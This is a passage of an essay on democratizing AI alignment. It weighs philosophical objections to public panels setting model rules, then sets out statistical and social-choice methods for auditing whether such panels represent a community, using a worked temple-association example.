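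Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the reasoning behind this idea. Reasonable people disagree about how a model should behave, and nobody can prove which rules are correct. A developer who imposes rules anyway may be coercing users without a justification they have to accept. If everyone affected had a say, the process might supply the justification that moral theory can't. For this to favour democratic decisions over expert ones, four things must be true:

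1. A model's rules can coerce people.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process would justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user, the user can buy it themselves or switch to another assistant. The refusal becomes coercive only when going elsewhere is very hard, for example because shops accept orders only through that assistant. A government could prevent this coercion by making sure people can choose between models with different rules, without holding a vote on any of them.

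Being able to choose among models protects users much better than it protects the people the models describe. An autistic job applicant can't choose which model a recruiter uses. More competition makes the problem worse for the Cree, because each additional model could output details of a private ceremony. The case for giving a community a binding say is therefore stronger when a model's rules affect people other than its users.

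The third condition is circular. A fair vote, for instance, assumes that everyone's vote should count equally, and somebody who rejects that assumption can reject the result. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on rules too vague to guide a model, and whoever fills in the details will then be imposing their own values again. Circularity is less of a problem for communities that already have a decision procedure, because members can dispute a council's decision under rules they already live by.

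Experts might also justify their rules without claiming to know the moral truth. One method, from the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, is to choose the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", $\sum_i p_i v_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that moral view $i$ is correct and $v_i$ is how good the option is on that view. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that retelling a ceremonial story is mildly good (+1) and a 40% chance that it is seriously wrong (−5). Retelling the story scores $0.6-2=-1.4$ and declining scores 0, so the model should decline, even though the developer thinks retelling it is probably fine.

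This protects the Cree without asking them, but the result depends on the developer setting the harm at −5. At −1, retelling the story would have scored 0.2 and the model would have retold it. The developer would struggle to set that number well without hearing from Cree people, so even this method needs their evidence, though it doesn't give them authority.

Supporters of democratic decision-making also argue that it produces better results. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but wrong about 98% of the time if each is right only 40% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem would also work for a group of experts. The theorem also assumes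 there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts about moral truth that motivated a vote.

They conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them while preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable. One way to combine them is to divide the work. For the advice about telling an employer, people with epilepsy could list what matters to them, employment lawyers could correct legal mistakes and add anything missing, and a larger panel of people with epilepsy could weigh the considerations.

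### Himmelreich's and Lafont's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five reasons not to involve more people more deeply in more decisions about AI:

- **Weak grounds.** The call for participation doesn't respond to a real demand for legitimacy. A newspaper, for example, doesn't need public permission for its style guide. This is a fair point about a model's tone, but less so about a model that employers use to screen applicants who can't refuse it.
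- **Redundancy.** Participation overlaps with institutions that already govern. Parliaments can and should make law on AI in hiring, but they rarely discuss how a model ought to speak to someone just diagnosed with autism, and Hindus across the world share no parliament.
- **Cost.** Participation uses up resources, which leads to injustices of its own. Asking unpaid volunteers about everything would favour people with spare time. A developer could instead pay a few people well and ask only about questions that affect them.
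- **Moral short-sightedness.** The public overlooks things, and involving it creates new moral problems. A majority may well ignore a community that makes up 1% of the population, which counts against national votes on that community's affairs but not against letting the community decide them.
- **The wrong remedy.** Participation doesn't fix the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. Someone whom a biased model has turned down for a job may need compensation much more than a seat on a panel, though a panel might help prevent the next case.

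Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead. His objections apply most strongly to inviting everybody to decide everything, and less to giving particular communities power over particular questions. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken.

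In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that people outside a panel have no good reason to defer blindly to its decision. A panel may mirror the public at the start, but its members then hear evidence and change their minds, so their conclusions may no longer match what the public thinks. Suppose a panel of Muslims ends up 60 to 40 in favour of a rule. A Muslim outside the panel who opposes the rule can't tell whether the same evidence would have persuaded them or left them among the 40. They can't remove the panel's members either. Lafont would rather use panels to start and inform public debate than to settle it.

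A panel can avoid asking for blind deference by publishing its reasons and sending its recommendation to a wider vote. Ireland did this with same-sex marriage and abortion, which voters decided by referendum. Preference data does much worse on Lafont's test, because annotators usually record a choice without giving an argument that others could examine.

However, users who don't defer to a panel defer instead to the developer's staff, whom they didn't choose and can't remove. Lafont's argument shows that a panel's word isn't enough to settle a question for everyone, but it gives no reason to think the company's word is better. It supports making both the panel and the company answer to a wider public.

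### Who is responsible for the decision

A company can also use a panel to make its own decisions look like the public's. Coyne warns that a developer can avoid responsibility for a decision it made by crediting it to annotators, so that critics blame the panel, or "the public", while the developer keeps control. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, similarly criticise technology companies for using the language of democracy without working out how people could govern AI collectively.

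One way to tell whether the panel or the company made a decision is to ask what would have happened if they had disagreed. OpenAI's participants did disagree with it about tailored political content, and OpenAI rejected their preference, so the resulting rule is OpenAI's, even though the public influenced its wording. OpenAI was fairly open about this, since it described its internal review and listed legitimacy among the exercise's limitations. If it had announced that 1,000 people around the world had chosen its policy on political persuasion, it would have shifted responsibility for its own decision onto them.

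Coyne's warning is a reason to describe a panel's power accurately, not to deny it real power. A developer could agree in writing that a Cree council decides whether its model may retell certain stories, and publish the agreement before it knows what the council will decide. The council would then share responsibility for the decision, but the developer would still be responsible for choosing which questions to hand over and for ensuring that the model follows the council's decisions. If the council approved a short summary of a ceremony and the model described the ceremony in full, the developer couldn't use the council's consent as a defense.

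## How representativeness could be audited

If a developer publishes its agreement with a Cree council, outsiders can check whether it complied, but they also need to check whether the people it consulted represented the community. "We consulted a representative panel" could mean that the panel resembled the community, that the developer chose it fairly, that the adopted rules reflect what members think, or that members accept the panel. One of these can be true when the others are false, so an auditor has to check each separately.

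| Question | What the auditor compares | Whose position it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Does the panel resemble the community? | The make-up of the panel and of the community | People who want a sample that mirrors the population |
| Was selection even-handed? | Different members' chances of joining | People who want a lottery; also supporters of elections, if some members could not vote or stand |
| Are the community's views covered? | What people said and what the developer adopted | People who value direct experience, and sceptics who want developers to record what individuals said |
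| Do members accept the speakers? | The opinions of members outside the panel | People who want representatives chosen by the community |

Before measuring anything, the auditor has to establish what the developer is claiming. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) advise auditors to ask what, and whom, a dataset should represent. They imagine a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese. The word *bicha* means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. A random sample of Portuguese-language text from the web would be mostly Brazilian. A developer could truthfully call it representative of Portuguese text online and still learn very little about how the program treats people in Angola.

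An example makes the four questions easier to compare. Suppose a temple association has 1,000 adult members, of whom 500 attend every week, 300 come only for festivals and 200 no longer attend. A developer asks whether its model should begin with scripture when a member wants advice about marriage. Among weekly attenders, 80% support this, as do 50% of festival attenders and 10% of non-attenders, for a total of 57% of all members.

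The developer then recruits a panel. Weekly attenders join at a rate of 6%, festival attenders at 3% and non-attenders at 1%, so the panel has 30, 9 and 2 members from these subgroups respectively. If panellists think like the rest of their subgroups, about 70% of the panel will support the rule. A real auditor would see the 70% but wouldn't know about the 57%.

### Does the panel resemble the community?

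Weekly attenders hold 73% of the panel's seats but make up half the temple's membership. An auditor can express this mismatch as a single number using total variation distance, which *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a proposal for scoring surveys, is based on. The auditor adds the absolute differences between each subgroup's share of the panel and its share of the community, then halves the total. For the temple this gives 0.23, which means that nine or ten of the 41 seats would have to go to different subgroups for the panel to match the membership.

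The developer could instead keep the panel and weight the answers. Each weekly attender would count for about 17 members, each festival attender for 33 and each non-attender for 100. On average, the weighted result would be 57%, which is correct. But the two non-attenders would carry a fifth of the weight. If the other panellists answer as expected, the estimate is 55% when both non-attenders oppose the rule and 65% when one of them supports it.

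Statisticians measure this loss of precision with a formula from Leslie Kish, which *weightflow* (2026), a description of software for weighting surveys, includes among its standard checks. If $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The temple panel's weights add up to 1,000 and the squares of those weights add up to about 38,333, so the effective sample size is about 26. The weighted estimate from the 41 panellists is roughly as precise as an estimate from 26 equally weighted people.

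Weighting also assumes that the people who joined think like those in their subgroup who didn't. Non-attenders who volunteer for a temple panel may well be fonder of the temple than most non-attenders. If half of these volunteers support the rule, the weighted estimate will average 65%, and neither the distance nor Kish's formula will reveal the bias.

An auditor can check only the attributes that somebody thought relevant and recorded. The panel that Sana and colleagues matched to American adults met its quotas on seven attributes, but country of residence was not one of them.

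### Was selection even-handed?

A panel can resemble a community even if the developer chose it unfairly. Someone at the company could hand-pick 21 weekly attenders, 12 festival attenders and 8 non-attenders and match the membership almost exactly. So the auditor also needs to know what happened to everyone who might have joined. For the temple panel, the records might show the following losses at each filter.

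| Subgroup | Members | Received the invitation | Volunteered | Passed screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly attenders | 500 | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| Festival attenders | 300 | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| Non-attenders | 200 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The developer advertised the panel in the temple's newsletter, which few non-attenders read. Among people who received the invitation, one in ten ended up on the panel, whichever subgroup they came from. Non-attenders were as willing to volunteer as anyone else, and the screening treated them no worse. Writing to every member would therefore improve their representation much more than changing the screening test would.

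Chance probably doesn't explain the shortage of non-attenders. If the developer had drawn 41 names from the full list by lottery, and everyone drawn had served, the panel would have had about eight non-attenders on average, with a less than 1% chance of two or fewer.

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed a way to summarise how uneven people's chances are. They worked at Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office, and called their measure the R-indicator:

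$$R=1-2S$$

$S$ is the standard deviation of people's chances of taking part. If everyone has the same chance, $S$ is 0 and $R$ is 1. The lowest possible value of $R$ is 0, when half the people are certain to take part and the other half certain not to. The average joining rate at the temple is 4.1%, so

$$S=\sqrt{0.5(0.06-0.041)^2+0.3(0.03-0.041)^2+0.2(0.01-0.041)^2}\approx 0.020$$

and $R$ is about 0.96. This looks excellent, but a weekly attender was six times as likely to join as a non-attender. $R$ is high only because all the joining rates are low, which leaves little room for them to differ. If every rate were ten times higher, the panel would have exactly the same make-up, but $R$ would fall to about 0.60. Schouten and colleagues noticed this paradox themselves.

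Dividing $S$ by the average rate gives the coefficient of variation, which is about 0.49 for the temple whether the rates are low or ten times higher. Moore, Durrant and Smith (2018) explain in *Data set representativeness during data collection in three UK social surveys* that low response rates are less likely to distort this measure. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of members' answers, about 0.50 here, also gives the largest possible error in the panel's average, which is 24 percentage points, compared with an actual error of 13. That limit holds only if chances of joining don't vary within the subgroups. An auditor of alignment data should therefore report the coefficient of variation, or at least include the joining rates whenever reporting $R$.

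Raising the response rate can make a developer's sample more or less representative, depending on who the extra respondents are. In a 1998 Dutch survey, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47% to 60% but made the sample slightly less representative. People receiving state benefits made up about 12.1% of those selected, but their share of respondents fell from 10.5% to 10.4%. People with a parent born abroad made up 15.0% of those selected, and their share of respondents fell from 12.9% to 12.5%.

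The same office later tried two ways of following up people who had not answered its labour force survey. Sending some of its best interviewers back to the households, with extra training and the option of offering incentives, made the sample more representative. A short questionnaire by web, paper or telephone made it less representative, because it mostly attracted the kinds of people who had already replied. Advertising the temple panel a second time in the same newsletter would probably make the panel less representative for the same reason.

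An auditor can also get too high an $R$ by miscalculating it. When there are very few people, differences between subgroups may not be statistically significant, and an auditor who leaves those differences out of the calculation will get a perfect 1. The calculation also has to start from the whole community, because starting from the 410 members who received the temple's invitation would give a perfect 1 by leaving out the 590 who didn't.

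Auditors cannot estimate people's chances of responding if nobody knows who saw the invitation. *The Global Representativeness Index* treats these chances as undefined for non-random samples and measures only how closely the resulting sample matches the population. Shlomo (2025) nevertheless includes a non-random sample among applications of R-indicators. For an open call on social media, an auditor could compare the panel with population figures, but could not tell whether the missing people refused or never heard about the call.

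### Why more annotators may not help

Suppose the developer recruits ten times as many temple members in the same uneven way, so that the panel has 300 weekly attenders, 90 festival attenders and 20 non-attenders. Support on the panel is still 70%, but the usual 95% confidence interval narrows from 56–84%, which just includes the true figure of 57%, to 66–74%, which excludes it. Recruiting more people this way makes the developer more confident in the estimate without correcting its bias.

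Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error. If $\bar Y_n$ is the average answer of the $n$ people in the sample and $\bar Y_N$ is the average in the population of $N$, then

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. Under a proper lottery, $\rho$ is zero on average. For the 41 temple panellists, the three terms are about 0.054, 4.84 and 0.495, which multiply to 0.13, the 13-point error. With 410 panellists, the middle term shrinks to 1.20, but the correlation grows to 0.22 because the larger sample has the same imbalance, so the product is still 0.13.

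In a large population, even a tiny correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer can make a huge sample much less accurate. Using a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between whether people reported their vote and whether they voted for Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

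The COVID-19 pandemic allowed an unusually clear test, because researchers could check survey estimates of vaccine uptake against the US government's count of vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
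| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave a tablet and internet access to those who lacked them. Its confidence intervals included the official figure for vaccine uptake in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users, and its organisers did not weight for education or race. In April 2021, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

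The Household Pulse survey is the more worrying case for an auditor. Its organisers did weight for education and race, so it matched American adults on both and would have passed a test of resemblance. Kish's formula would still have given an effective sample size of roughly 16,000, but Bradley and colleagues put it below 750 once they took the survey's error into account. The formula measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, not whether the respondents were representative.

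Auditors of alignment data will rarely have an official count to check against. They can partly make up for this by adding a question whose true answer is known. If the temple knows that 35% of members voted in its last committee election, and 70% of panellists say they did, the panel has far too many active members. But the correlation in Meng's formula is specific to each question, so a panel could have the right share of voters and still misrepresent members' views on marriage.

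### Are the community's views covered?

Even with a well-chosen panel, a developer can ignore a large part of it when adopting rules. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine preferences, test for this with a criterion called justified representation. If a community has $n$ members and the developer adopts $k$ clauses, a group of $n/k$ members is large enough to deserve one. For the temple's 1,000 members and ten clauses, that means 100 people. The developer fails the test if 100 members all support the same proposed clause but none of them approves any adopted clause.

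The words "at least one of them" make this a weak guarantee. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) also defines a strong version, which requires an adopted clause that everyone in the group approves. Sometimes no set of clauses can meet that standard, so auditors generally have to use a weaker one.

The basic test is easy to run if members have voted on the clauses. For each proposed clause, the auditor counts the supporters who approve none of the adopted clauses, and the adopted set fails if that count reaches 100 for any clause. Suppose 150 non-attenders want the model to leave religion out of marriage advice unless the user brings it up, and the developer rejects the clause. If 120 of them approve none of the adopted clauses, the set fails. But if 60 of the 150 approve an adopted clause about honesty, at most 90 remain and the set passes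 this check, even though the honesty clause doesn't address religion in marriage advice.

A developer could therefore pass the test by adopting a few clauses that almost everybody likes and filling the remaining places however it wants. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of choosing seven opinions, where two very popular ones might satisfy the test and leave the other five unconstrained. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each chosen opinion to represent about the same number of people. At the temple, the honesty clause could then represent only about 100 members, and the developer would need other clauses for the remaining 900.

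Uneven selection can also hide a failure of coverage. If the auditor has votes only from the 41 panellists, a group must have at least five of them to deserve one of ten clauses. The two non-attenders can never reach that number, although the 200 people they represent could form two groups of 100. If the auditor applies the survey weights, each non-attender counts for 100 members, and one person's vote can make the whole set of clauses fail. The only good solution is to hear from more non-attenders.

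De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) applied justified representation to real deliberative polls in *Question the Questions*. In these polls, a cross-section of the public discusses an issue in small groups and then questions experts. Participants propose far more questions than there is time to ask, and a moderator usually chooses among them. De and colleagues looked for the largest group whose members would all prefer the same omitted question to every question the moderator chose. They divided the size of that group by $n/k$, so a score above 1 means the selection failed.

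The moderators' selections failed in six of 12 sessions. Two of the failures were at Community Forums that Meta held to ask the public about AI chatbots and agents. The worst score, 2.23, came from a 2023 forum where 293 people proposed questions and the experts heard 11. A group of about 27 people was large enough to deserve a question, but roughly 60 people preferred one that the moderator had left out. Choosing 11 questions at random would have done better, with an average score of about 1.27.

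Questions chosen or written by computer generally did better. An optimisation program that chose from participants' own questions scored 0.53 or less in every session. Questions written by GPT-4o usually passed, though they scored slightly above 1 on average in both sessions of the 2023 forum. The best of 100 attempts by GPT-4o passed in every session. The program's advantage is that participants can recognise their own words, but De and colleagues note that it may be too slow to use live at a large event.

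They did not know what participants thought of one another's questions, so they estimated it from how similar the wording was. This is a reasonable shortcut for finding duplicates, but people can use similar words for different purposes. "Will this protect children?" might come from a parent who wants a stricter model or from one who thinks the company is using children as an excuse. A developer that lets panellists vote on proposed clauses, as *Collective Constitutional AI* did, gives its auditor better evidence.

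Views can also disappear when somebody summarises them. In 2025 and 2026 Canada's government asked the public about its AI strategy and used language models, with some human review, to process more than 64,000 answers. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, analysed responses from 2,496 people about education and 2,757 about trust in AI. Mahajan scored each response by its similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in the government's six-sentence summary of that topic.

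On average, six responses drawn at random would have covered the rest better than the government's summaries did. The summaries scored 9.1% lower than the random draws on education and 8.0% lower on trust. Style may explain part of the gap, since one citizen's answer reads more like another's than government prose does, and Mahajan found that people's writing style affected their scores.

Mahajan also counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below average, which came to 16.9% and 15.3%. Those totals are weak evidence, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line however good the summary is. Who scored low is more telling. The low scorers included 88% of a cluster of people who distrusted technology and its oversight and 79% of a cluster who criticised how schools adopt technology, but nobody who wrote about workforce skills.

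The summaries represented some critics better than others. Fewer than 1% of a cluster sceptical of AI in education fell below the line, compared with half of a cluster that asked for transparency and regulation. An auditor who used this method on a developer's panel should read a sample of the low-scoring answers to check whether the summary missed their point or only used different words.

### Do members accept the speakers?

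The other 959 temple members can say whether they accept the panel, but only if somebody asks them. An auditor could survey them as follows:

1. Draw 100 names at random from each subgroup, leaving out the panellists, and try to reach each person by post, by telephone and finally with a visit.
2. Ask whether they had heard of the panel, since people may be unaware of those who speak for them. Few residents of Lusaka knew about the research boards there.
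3. Give them a one-page account of who sat on the panel, how the developer chose them, what it asked, and what it adopted and refused.
4. Ask whether they agree with the rule about scripture.
5. Ask separately whether they accept these people speaking for members on this subject, and whether they would still accept them if the panel had decided the other way. "I don't know enough to say" should be one of the answers.
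6. Invite objections to a rule, to a speaker or to being counted as part of the community at all, and let people choose whether to give their names.

Sampling 100 people from each subgroup over-represents non-attenders so that the auditor can estimate their views to within about ten percentage points. The auditor then weights the answers to get a figure for the whole membership. These weights are far less extreme than the panel's, because no respondent represents more than about five members.

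The opinions of people who dislike the rule matter most. Suppose 93% of the rule's supporters accept the panel but only 25% of its opponents do. Overall acceptance is about 64%, which a developer could present as a mandate. But most people seem to judge the panel by whether it agreed with them, so it has given the rule's opponents little reason to accept the decision. Acceptance by 60% of opponents would be much better evidence of legitimacy.

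The auditor can also test this by showing everyone in the sample the rules but giving only half of them the account of how the panel worked. If opponents of a rule are no more willing to live with it when they get the account, the panel has added little in their view. The comparison is useful because people often tell an interviewer that a process sounds fair, even when it doesn't make them more willing to accept the rules.

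People who don't reply create the same problem here as on the panel. If 60% of the sample respond and 80% of those accept the speakers, acceptance in the whole sample could be from 48% to 88%. Counting silence as consent would give the top figure. An auditor should report the full range. They should also compare the response rates of weekly attenders and non-attenders before treating a figure near the middle as a reliable estimate.

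If the model's advice about marriage led a non-attender's relatives to find out about a divorce, the survey would record only one "no". The auditor could therefore also keep a log of objections, with the rule concerned, the harm described, the developer's reply and the date. The log could stay open after the survey closes, because many harms will appear only once people use the model.

A survey can't give the panel the authority that a prior election would have, because members who say they accept the speakers gain no power to remove them. People who think members should choose their representatives would therefore want the survey to also ask whom members would rather send, and would want the developer to promise to act on the answer.

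### The records an auditor needs

None of these checks is possible if the developer has thrown away the evidence. An auditor would need at least the following records:

- **Invitations.** Whom the developer or its vendor tried to reach, through which channel, in which language and when. Without these, nobody could have traced the temple's problem to its newsletter.
- **Refusals.** How many people declined, from which subgroups, and their reasons if they gave any. Several people who turn down the same confidentiality agreement are telling the developer something about the agreement.
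- **Exclusions.** Everyone whom the developer screened out or removed later, with the rule it applied and the person who applied it. If annotators lost their places for disagreeing with the majority, this is where the auditor will find out.
- **Payments.** What each person received, who paid it, and any other work they do for the developer.
- **Questions and dissent.** The exact wording and the options on offer, the votes, and any minority reports.
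- **Use of the input.** Which clause or batch of training data each contribution affected, and the reason for each rejection. Mahajan could compare Canada's summaries with what people had written only because the original responses were available.

Existing documentation forms cover some of what an auditor would need. Datasheets for datasets, a template proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, have developers record who collected the data, how they were paid and whether people consented. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) offers a similar form for annotation, which covers how a developer words the task, selects annotators, chooses a platform and analyses the results. Both forms would help an auditor reconstruct how the developer chose its annotators. But they were designed to document datasets, so a developer could probably complete them without listing who refused an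 invitation or asking whether a community accepts the people who speak for it.

A developer that recruits through a vendor may not have these records. It would have to require them in the contract before recruitment starts, because the vendor can't list refusals it didn't record. The vendor could give each person a code and keep the names itself, so that the auditor can follow someone from invitation to panel without the developer learning who they are.

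### Obstacles to an honest audit

The records that make an audit possible can also expose people. Suppose the developer reports that 28 of the 41 temple panellists supported the rule, including 24 weekly attenders and four festival attenders. Even if the report omits the figure for the two non-attenders, anyone can subtract and find that both opposed the rule. To prevent this, the developer would have to merge that subgroup with another or withhold a second figure as well. The auditor can examine the full records in confidence, but then the public has to trust the auditor's result.

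Measuring selection can be even more intrusive than publishing votes, because it requires information about people who never agreed to take part. Moore and colleagues could link British survey samples to census records, which described the households that had not responded. Nobody should build an equivalent list of gay people in a country that imprisons them. There, an auditor might have to give up on measuring joining rates, rely on coverage and anonymous objections, and report that nobody knows how representative the panel is.

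Many communities also have no agreed list of members, and the definition of membership can decide the result. If the temple's committee rules that people who have stopped attending are no longer members, the community shrinks to 800. Support for the rule rises to 69%, and support on the remaining panel to 73%. The error drops from 13 points to about four, and the coefficient of variation from 0.49 to 0.30, although nobody has recruited anyone new. An auditor should calculate the results under each definition that members seriously defend and publish them side by side.

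No committee could make such a ruling for people with epilepsy. The auditor could compare a panel with health surveys that record age, income and severity of seizures, but those surveys also miss people without a diagnosis. It would be more honest to report which parts of the community the developer can show it reached than to give the panel an overall score.

Developers will usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Some of these audits can still be useful. *Question the Questions*, three of whose six authors list an affiliation with Meta's AI research lab, reported that Meta's own forum had the worst result of the 12 sessions. But outsiders can't count on insiders to publish bad news. The community could help appoint the auditor, an independent fund could pay the fee, and the contract could let the auditor publish without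 the developer's approval.

Developers who know how auditors score panels can also build panels to pass. The hand-picked temple panel of 21, 12 and 8 matches the membership almost perfectly. Since 20 non-attenders support the rule, the developer could easily find eight of them and fill every other seat with supporters too. The panel would then back the rule unanimously and still pass the resemblance test. The same thing can happen by accident if a developer tries several recruitment agencies and keeps the panel whose answers it likes best.

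Auditors can make this harder by waiting until the panel has met to choose some of the attributes they will check, and by asking for the records of every panel the developer tried, including those it abandoned. They could also ask the developer's question to their own random sample of 100 members. At the temple, support in that sample would probably be between 47% and 67%, and the developer would have to explain why its own panel was unanimous.
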